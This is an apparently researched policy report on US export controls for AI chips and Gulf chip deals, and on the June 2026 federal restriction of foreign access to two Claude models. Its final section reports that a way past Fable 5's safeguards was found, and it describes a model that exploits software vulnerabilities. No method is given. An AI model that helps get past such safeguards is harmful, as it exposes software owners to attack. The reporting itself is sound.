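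Chinese companies could still rent advanced AI chips after the October 2023 rules. The rules covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention Chinese companies that used someone else's chips over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. Many of the new data centres there sold computing power to China.

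The Biden administration tried to regulate the whole world at once in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence for advanced chips everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Few limits |
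| Second | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states | A national cap equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with some exceptions |
| Third | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Almost none |

A small buyer outside the third tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies that met security requirements could apply for much larger allowances. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights. These covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not open models, whose developers publish the weights.

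The diffusion rule offered a fixed reward for political cooperation. A second-tier government could double its chip cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Every such government knew the terms, and none could get better ones by flattering the president or promising to invest.

Supporters thought the caps would keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and allied countries and stop any state from buying far more chips than it needed. Nvidia and other critics argued that second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Several allies also resented being placed in the second tier, including members of the European Union whose neighbours were in the first.

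In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, along with the controls on weights and the scheme for trusted data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No government bought chips under the caps, so there is no evidence on how many would have signed agreements to raise them.

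### Approving sales to China

By January 2026 the United States was willing to sell China some chips it had previously refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

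The exporter must certify that it has enough supply for American customers and that the Chinese orders won't take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Meeting these published conditions only qualifies an application for case-by-case review. BIS expected to receive about 100 more applications a year after the change, since companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal.

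The US government has also sought a share of chip sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences, and in December Trump said it would take 25 per cent on the H200. Such payments were legally doubtful because the Constitution bans export taxes. But the more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips, which are made in Taiwan, have to enter the country first. Since January 2026, a 25 per cent import tariff has applied to H200s that pass through the country.

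Washington thus found a way to charge for its permission, with the selling company or its customers paying. By Wagner's argument, taking the money leaves Washington with less to trade for a change in Chinese policy.

### The remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with remote access to rented AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. A foreign government that wants an exception may now need support from several parts of the administration.

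An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another D:5 country. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. They would fill 95 standard eight-chip servers, which together draw about one megawatt before cooling. In 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

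Because the threshold is fixed, fewer chips will be needed to reach it as chips improve. National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s are enough. The threshold is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the diffusion rule would have let a small buyer import each year, although that allowance counted purchases and the new threshold counts computing power that restricted companies can use.

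BIS also announced that an older control already applies to renting. In its reading, the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rules have always covered a data centre in which a company from a restricted country uses more than half of the computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Share of total | TPP rented | More than half? | More than 12 million TPP? |
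|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.1 million | No | No |

The share test could make some past deals illegal, and BIS has invited companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's account of the old law contestable. The ambiguity gives officials leverage over firms that believed they were obeying the rules, since BIS can choose which to pursue.

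Operators can't avoid the 12 million limit by splitting their machines among several buildings that share work as one system. The limit also covers a non-Chinese company that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay below the limit at each one. It would struggle to train one large model that way, though it could run many copies of a smaller one. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were not exported.

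Enforcement depends on the sellers. A chip exporter has to collect evidence that the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The rules still apply after delivery, so an operator that starts with European customers and later passes the threshold with Chinese ones needs its own licence, even if it bought the chips years earlier.

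BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or posts to show a customer, because it considers them less of a threat. The exporter must report the details, and systems that generate text or images don't qualify. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to require a licence for recommender systems after 90 days, which would contradict the exemption.

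Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions", which can affect only later purchases. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time and receives no answer. Such an operator would have a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers before anyone ordered it to.

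### Five countries and an American exemption

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a move to a less favourable BIS country group.

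Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, although their suppliers must report the shipments every month. These companies still need a licence if they provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. In Malaysia, an American cloud company can therefore import chips for ordinary customers without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. This favours American cloud companies and steers the country's computing towards providers that Washington can order to close an account. If local firms lose business, however, the Malaysian government has a complaint to raise in its next trade negotiation.

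The rule can also hurt countries that Washington wasn't targeting. Another part of it tries to stop Chinese firms from having their own chip designs made at foreign factories by limiting which designers can qualify as "authorized". Holland & Knight point out that designers based in Israel can't qualify. Unless BIS has already approved them individually, they need its permission to have certain advanced chips made abroad, which gives the Israeli government something new to ask Washington for.

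### What the controls can obtain

The United States can use export controls to keep AI chips from a rival or to induce other governments to help do so. Smuggling limits how well either works. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the smuggling can be observed. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

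More recently, investigators found Nvidia's B300, a chip too powerful to qualify under the January policy, in a data centre that China Telecom used (Tom's Hardware, *New US rules aim to close loophole*). Megaspeed may be a larger case. One of its executives reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

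The controls have probably made computing more expensive and less convenient for Chinese companies, though nobody can say by how much, and these cases don't show that the controls failed. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support, and many lawyers considered renting legal before November, so a Chinese company that could rent had little reason to smuggle. Closing the rental route may increase smuggling.

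The United States also needs help from other governments. It can offer Malaysia faster licences in return, but helping is expensive for Malaysia if Chinese tenants pay for much of a data centre. The record of arms sales suggests that Washington will do better to ask for inspections than to ask Malaysia to send those tenants away.

### The satellite precedent

American satellite makers have already faced a strict version of these controls. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built satellite, crashed just after launch. Engineers from two American companies helped review the failure, and a congressional committee later concluded that China could have used their advice to improve its missiles. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

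Under the munitions rules, a single American part could bring an entire foreign satellite under American control. A European maker that used such a part needed the US government's permission to sell the satellite and couldn't launch it on a Chinese rocket. Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore offered satellites it described as free of American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American manufacturers lost market share, and their component suppliers lost foreign customers for parts that weren't sensitive.

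In 2012 the Defense and State Departments recommended relaxing the controls on most communications satellites, and Congress gave the president the power to do so the following year. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in 2014, but exports to China remained forbidden.

The controls did keep American satellites off Chinese rockets, which shut China's launch industry out of much of the world market for years. Satellite orders also fell after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, and European governments had their own reasons to support European manufacturers, so the controls can't account for all of the American losses. Building satellites without American parts also proved harder than the advertising implied. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American electronics maker, agreed to an $8 million penalty for unauthorised exports. Thales Alenia Space gave up its line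 of satellites without American parts, saying American suppliers had misinformed it about the legal status of some parts.

The remote-access rule works the same way, since a foreign company can't avoid it by putting American chips in a foreign-made server. But replacing the American part is much harder for AI than it was for satellites. European firms already made most of what a satellite needed, whereas BIS also claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. To avoid American controls entirely, a company would need factories that don't use that technology as well as a different chip design.

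An easier option for a data-centre owner is to keep its American chips for customers that the US government accepts and buy Chinese chips to serve everyone else.

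## What have the Gulf states given and received for AI chips?

Since 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf, because American officials feared the chips would reach China. Washington granted few licences for two years, but has since agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar buy chips in bulk. The three governments have promised investment, security measures and political support. The largest figures in the headlines are promised amounts. Licences came months later and covered fewer chips, and neither side has published how many have arrived.

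### G42 drops its Chinese suppliers

The UAE made its clearest concession before any of the large deals. G42, the Emirati AI company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, had used Huawei equipment and owned part of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. G42 gave up both in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. That April Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and took a seat on its board. The partnership depended largely on G42's promise to end its ties with Huawei, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*. Microsoft and G42 signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. They consulted both governments on it, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

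In 2021 the UAE let an F-35 purchase lapse rather than remove Huawei equipment from its national telephone network. Removing it from one company, G42, cost far less, and G42 got money and an influential American shareholder in return. The promise also binds only G42. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), points out that Emirati state funds still invest in China, including Mubadala, which is a shareholder in G42.

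Microsoft gained access to AI chips in the UAE before G42 did. The Biden administration approved some chip shipments to the country late in its term, but G42 still had no licence of its own when President Donald Trump took office. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE.

### The framework of May 2025

When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a partnership on AI. In the official text, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States agreed to help launch a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that would meet American security standards. The whole Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centres today. The two governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in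 the United States. The framework is only a few paragraphs long and does not specify a number of chips or a sum of money.

Officials who spoke to journalists anonymously said Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American cloud companies operating there. The UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received. Middle East AI News reports instead that the UAE would match its spending on AI infrastructure at home, which would be a larger sum because it includes buildings and power. Neither government has published a formula.

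Before Trump's trip, American officials had at one point planned to approve only about 100,000 chips a year. The UAE's alternatives to American chips do not easily explain the fivefold increase. Huawei was offering Emirati customers a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China, and it had found few takers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that Washington had to move quickly or Huawei would win these customers. Other officials disagreed because they thought a company that could spare only a few thousand chips was not much of a competitor.

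The US government's goals probably helped the UAE more than the option of buying from Huawei did. The administration wanted to announce foreign investment and spread American technology to as many countries as possible, and Nvidia and OpenAI stood to gain from the campus. Some officials thought the United States had won too few concessions, especially on China, in return for the larger number of chips, and that the accord lacked detailed security conditions.

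### Licences and shipments

By October 2025, nearly five months after the framework, BIS had issued its first licences under it, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. None were for G42. An American official told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, that the approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. Further licences would depend partly on how those plans went. The pace frustrated some Emirati officials.

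Washington had leverage at this stage because it had promised chips but not yet released them, and it asked for something the UAE could easily do. That resembles the arms deals in which suppliers did best. But the official would not give the value of the chips or the investment, so nobody outside the two governments can check whether the two values matched.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it was reportedly due to receive. In a statement the same day, Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to the United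 States, mentioned the decision alongside his country's investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories.

The US and the UAE agreed in May 2025 to set up a working group within 30 days. Its first interministerial meeting took place on 26 March 2026, during the American war with Iran. The US called its commitments "ironclad" but made continued access conditional on "demonstrable security compliance", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. In May 2026 Al Otaiba announced that the first batch of chips had arrived, but he did not say how many.

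A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so G42's 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts. Half a million would need nearly 1 gigawatt, the capacity of the campus's entire first phase. Officials have variously said that 250, 300 and 500 megawatts are due to open in 2026.

The UAE also agreed to let its chips be monitored. G42 is building what it calls a common operating picture, a system that would use cryptography to track the work done on its chips and let American partners see in real time whether anybody unauthorised had access. This could give Washington information that it would otherwise need inspectors and a cooperative host to obtain. It is unclear how far the system has progressed, since G42 and its partners were "exploring" it in March 2026 and the embassy now describes a pilot. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible, has called the arrangement voluntary,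 which suggests that G42 could end it.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced individual licences for some Emirati buyers with a standing permission, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

BIS removed the UAE from two lists of countries restricted over concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and added it to Country Group A:5. The benefits extend beyond AI, as approved Emirati buyers can now get certain military goods, satellites and equipment for oil production or civil nuclear power without individual licences. BIS also dropped special restrictions on exports for drones and rockets that can fly 300 kilometres or more.

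BIS kept its chip licence requirement for the UAE after promoting the country to group A:5, with exceptions for a short list of buyers. BIS does not enforce this worldwide requirement against other A:5 countries, and taking the UAE off the missile list would have removed the remaining ground for enforcing it there. BIS therefore added a special provision to keep the requirement in place.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a licence | Wider A:5 benefits | Time limit |
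|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | None stated |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | No, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them | None stated |

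The permission for government agencies does not cover their contractors, which matters because state-linked companies do much of the country's technical work. The eight American companies are on the list permanently, while G42 and Core42 are on it for 270 days.

BIS cited several reasons for easing export controls for the UAE, including the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, which the United States had granted in September 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war with Iran. Other reasons were trade, Emirati investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion", and the UAE's own export controls, which a BIS officer stationed there helps to enforce. BIS put the defence partnership and the war first in its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

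The weight given to the war suggests a reward for past help, which would leave the recipient free to behave differently next time. The time limit on G42's permission gives Washington more to bargain with, but BIS set no maximum quantity for G42 and Core42, so until April they can order as many chips as Nvidia will supply. A buyer that fears losing its permission has a strong reason to order early, and Washington can't take back chips that have already arrived.

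### Does G42 have to become American?

In the introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". The binding text at the end of the rule does not mention nationality. Under that text, their permission "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS gives notice otherwise. On a strict reading, becoming American would not by itself renew the permission, and BIS could extend it for a company that stayed Emirati.

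*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a Skadden client memorandum by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, quotes the clause with a different deadline, 10 April. The rule's introduction and binding text both give 6 April, which is 270 days after the rule took effect.

To renew, the companies would ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days, based on a general assessment of American interests. Because the procedure is quick and the criteria are very loose, a renewal could easily come to depend on investment or an unrelated dispute.

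Nobody outside the government seems to know what G42 would have to do to become a US company. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares or put the sensitive parts of its business under a separate American-controlled board. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS treated a company as American if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in the United States, but it has not said that this test applies to G42.

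Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Bloomberg did not name a potential buyer, and G42 said only that it already has American shareholders and subsidiaries and regularly considers its options.

A sale to American owners would damage part of G42's business. G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing that stays under the customer's own jurisdiction, but American investigators with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's offer. The UAE would also lose control of the company it built to become a serious participant in AI.

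However, missing the deadline may hurt G42 less than the wording suggests. The company would return to applying for licences, and BIS now normally approves chip sales to the UAE. It would face delays and more official discretion, but it would keep the chips already delivered. Some American companies also have reason to support G42. Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake own shares in it and would lose money if its supply stopped, and Emirati funds help finance American AI developers. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring.

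That seems the likelier outcome, since Washington gains more from a deadline it can renew than from carrying out the threat. Still, the administration has taken a stake in Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it a veto over some company decisions. It may really want ownership in G42 too.

### Saudi Arabia

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman got most of what he wanted from one visit to the White House in November 2025. Trump agreed to sell Saudi Arabia F-35 fighters and named it a Major Non-NATO Ally, and the two governments signed a memorandum on AI. The next day, the United States approved 35,000 chips for Humain. The crown prince raised his promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

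Saudi Arabia was promised F-35s without recognising Israel. The UAE had recognised Israel before the first Trump administration offered it the same aircraft in 2020, so Riyadh made a smaller political concession. But the promise is worth little until the aircraft arrive, since the UAE had a signed agreement and received none.

By the end of August 2026, Humain was running AMD's MI355X processors in Saudi Arabia (The National, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, 2026), and its cloud service was operating on Nvidia's B300 systems (TelecomTV, *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*). Neither article includes the number of chips. In October, Humain agreed with Nvidia to plan another 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an American customer it has not named (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

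Saudi Arabia's legal position is weaker than the UAE's. Humain has a licence that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE's access is written into the regulations. Park attributes the gap mostly to the UAE's closer defence ties with Washington and to the BIS officer posted there, who makes it easier for Washington to judge Emirati compliance. She doubts that links with China explain it, because both countries have them and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023. She also suggests, with less confidence, that timing played a part, since the UAE concluded its framework six months earlier.

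Saudi Arabia brought its AI business together under Humain only in 2025, so it could not offer Washington an equivalent of G42's well-publicised break with Huawei.

### Qatar

Qatar came last and received the largest single approval. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced that it had agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, a state-owned company, and the rest are for American companies' data centres in the country.

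Spread over the 25 months to the end of 2028, Qatar's 300,000 chips come to about 144,000 a year, less than a third of the rate reported for the UAE, and G42 has had no numerical limit since July. The Wall Street Journal called Qatar's total larger than the 35,000 chips that Washington had approved for each of its neighbours. This is true of the individual approvals, but it makes Qatar look more favoured than it is. Qatar's own company does get a larger share, a third instead of a fifth.

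The Commerce Department attached conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks, which BIS is to monitor. Its announcement cited an economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion" that Trump had agreed with Qatar in May 2025. It did not mention any new investment, any requirement that Qatar match the chips dollar for dollar, or any Qatari company giving up Chinese suppliers. There may be private terms, but under the published ones Qatar gave less than the UAE had, perhaps because a government that has supplied one Gulf state finds it awkward to refuse the next.

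Qatar had other reasons to expect American goodwill. It hosts the largest American air base in the region, and in 2025 it gave the US government a Boeing 747 to use as a presidential aircraft. No public document links the base or the aircraft to the chips.

| | Promised | Permitted | Known to have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth for G42 | Several billion dollars' worth by October 2025; up to 35,000 for G42 in November; no licence needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | Microsoft's earlier chips; a first batch by May 2026, size undisclosed |
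| Saudi Arabia | Up to 1 gigawatt of AMD-based computing by 2030, and other plans with Nvidia | Up to 35,000 for Humain in November 2025 | AMD and Nvidia systems in use by September 2026, size undisclosed |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Agreed in November 2026 | None announced |

American companies would own most of these chips, at least in the UAE and Qatar. Hosting them gives a Gulf government jobs, faster service and perhaps some leverage over the owners, but it can't treat them as its own computing power. The arrangement also reduces the risk of diversion and brings American cloud companies new business, so Washington is conceding less than the total number of chips implies.

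### How much of the investment is new?

The UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years is the largest sum in any of these bargains. The White House announced it in March 2025, after a visit by Sheikh Tahnoon and before the chip framework. The administration could reasonably see it as an opening offer for chips, and the working group later treated the investment and the chips together.

The UAE's commitment works out at $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's annual economic output. Abu Dhabi has some of the world's largest sovereign funds and can also borrow, so this is not impossible. But as of October 2025 the UAE had not divided the total into projects, and its embassy describes the money as a commitment "to its partnership with the United States", which need not mean spending in the United States. The embassy also mentions investing hundreds of billions in AI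 infrastructure "in both countries". Any of that money spent in Abu Dhabi would fund the UAE's own programme, so it would hardly count as payment for the chips.

BIS cited more than $1 trillion in Emirati investment when describing the UAE as an existing source of direct investment. It did not explain whether the figure meant money already invested, money promised or both, so the figure doesn't settle how much the UAE gave for chips. The embassy's examples of cooperation include GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that Mubadala has backed for more than 15 years. Mubadala did not make that substantial investment in exchange for AI chips.

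The matching commitment is a better guide to what the chips cost the UAE. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, 500,000 chips a year would cost $25 billion, and ten years of matching would come to $250 billion, under a fifth of the $1.4 trillion pledge. At the pace Washington has licensed chips, the total would be much smaller. The rest of the pledge has no known connection to chip deliveries, and there is no known penalty if the UAE falls short.

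Some projects can be confirmed. Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York state from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. It raised $550 million for its US construction from HSBC, a British bank, so even this project relies partly on outside money. Emirati funds have also backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though the size of their stakes is unclear, according to EnterpriseAM.

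Whether this money counts as a concession depends on where it would otherwise have gone. Sovereign funds were buying American assets long before anyone rationed chips, because the returns were good. An investor that earns a normal return on money it would have placed in the United States anyway has given up nothing. The UAE even gained from this side of the bargain, since Washington promised to make the funds' investments easier. Skadden's lawyers note that companies on the July list will also have fewer mandatory filings with the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Wagner's condition for a political exchange is that the receiver gains more from the concession than the giver loses. The investments easily meet it, because Trump can announce a very large figure while Abu Dhabi keeps the assets.

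The other two pledges are no firmer. Qatar's $1.2 trillion is more than five times its annual output, and the White House described it as "economic exchange", which includes trade. The White House announced $243.5 billion in deals at the time, including a $96 billion Qatar Airways order for Boeing aircraft. Saudi Arabia's original $600 billion included an arms package of nearly $142 billion. Buying weapons and airliners brings American companies revenue, but it is not investment, and Qatar Airways would need aircraft even if its government did not want chips.

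### The stake in World Liberty Financial

The Trump family's business interests may also explain Washington's generosity to the UAE. The family part-owns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. In January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration, Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, agreed to buy 49 per cent of it for $500 million. The deal became public only a year later. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42 and MGX, so he stood to gain from the chip decisions.

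MGX also used USD1, a digital coin that World Liberty issues and that holders can exchange for a dollar, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The issuer of such a coin invests the dollars behind it and earns the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation.

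Democrats in Congress have asked whether these payments influenced the approvals. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule, and other Democratic lawmakers promised to investigate if their party won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) also reports a lawsuit under the Constitution's ban on officeholders accepting payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent.

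World Liberty has called any link between its deal and the chip decisions "100% false", and the White House has denied wrongdoing. Trump said he had not known about the investment and that his family handled the business.

The sequence of approvals does not fit a simple purchase well. The first licences, issued in October 2025, left out G42, nine months after the stake in World Liberty. In November G42 got the same allowance as Saudi Arabia's Humain, and Qatar has since obtained many chips too. The allegation includes no comparable stake in World Liberty by the Saudi or Qatari state. The administration also had public reasons for favouring the UAE, above all the war.

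Other facts are harder to dismiss. In the months after the investment, American plans grew from 100,000 chips a year to 500,000, over the objections of some officials. In its July rule, BIS promised favourable treatment to only one company outside the approved list, MGX, and gave no reason. Even if the public reasons are all sincere, the payments could have made officials less inclined to press for better terms. Only internal records or testimony could show whether they did.

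The stake matters for leverage even if it changed no decision in 2025. The family can keep the money it received for the shares, but the company now has a 49 per cent owner with close ties to a foreign government, and its income depends partly on customers such as Binance continuing to hold its coins. A president who let G42's permission lapse in April 2027 would be acting against his family's business partner.

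## What happened when Washington restricted foreign access to two frontier models?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model for the first time. It required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, and both went offline within hours.

### Eighteen days in June

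Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. According to the company, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert, so Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners that use it to defend important software. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to the public worldwide.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad or give any "foreign person" access, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The order covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could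 not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers who bought the models through large cloud companies lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Buying from several cloud companies therefore gave no protection.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
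|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to selected partners | Available to the public worldwide |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | No licence needed for approved partners and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's own foreign staff | Still offline |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Back for approved American organisations | Back worldwide, with stricter safeguards |

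The letter of 26 June listed the approved partners in an annex, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he removed the licence requirement altogether. Anthropic said after this that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

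### The dispute over the reasons

Lutnick's first letter did not explain what had alarmed the government. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

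In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

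After two weeks of work with officials, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company said that every other model it tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. If so, withholding Fable 5 kept little from foreign intelligence services. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published tests of its own.

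In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the original and the revised safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, because a single gap in strong safeguards can still be serious, but together they make the case for an immediate worldwide order look weaker.

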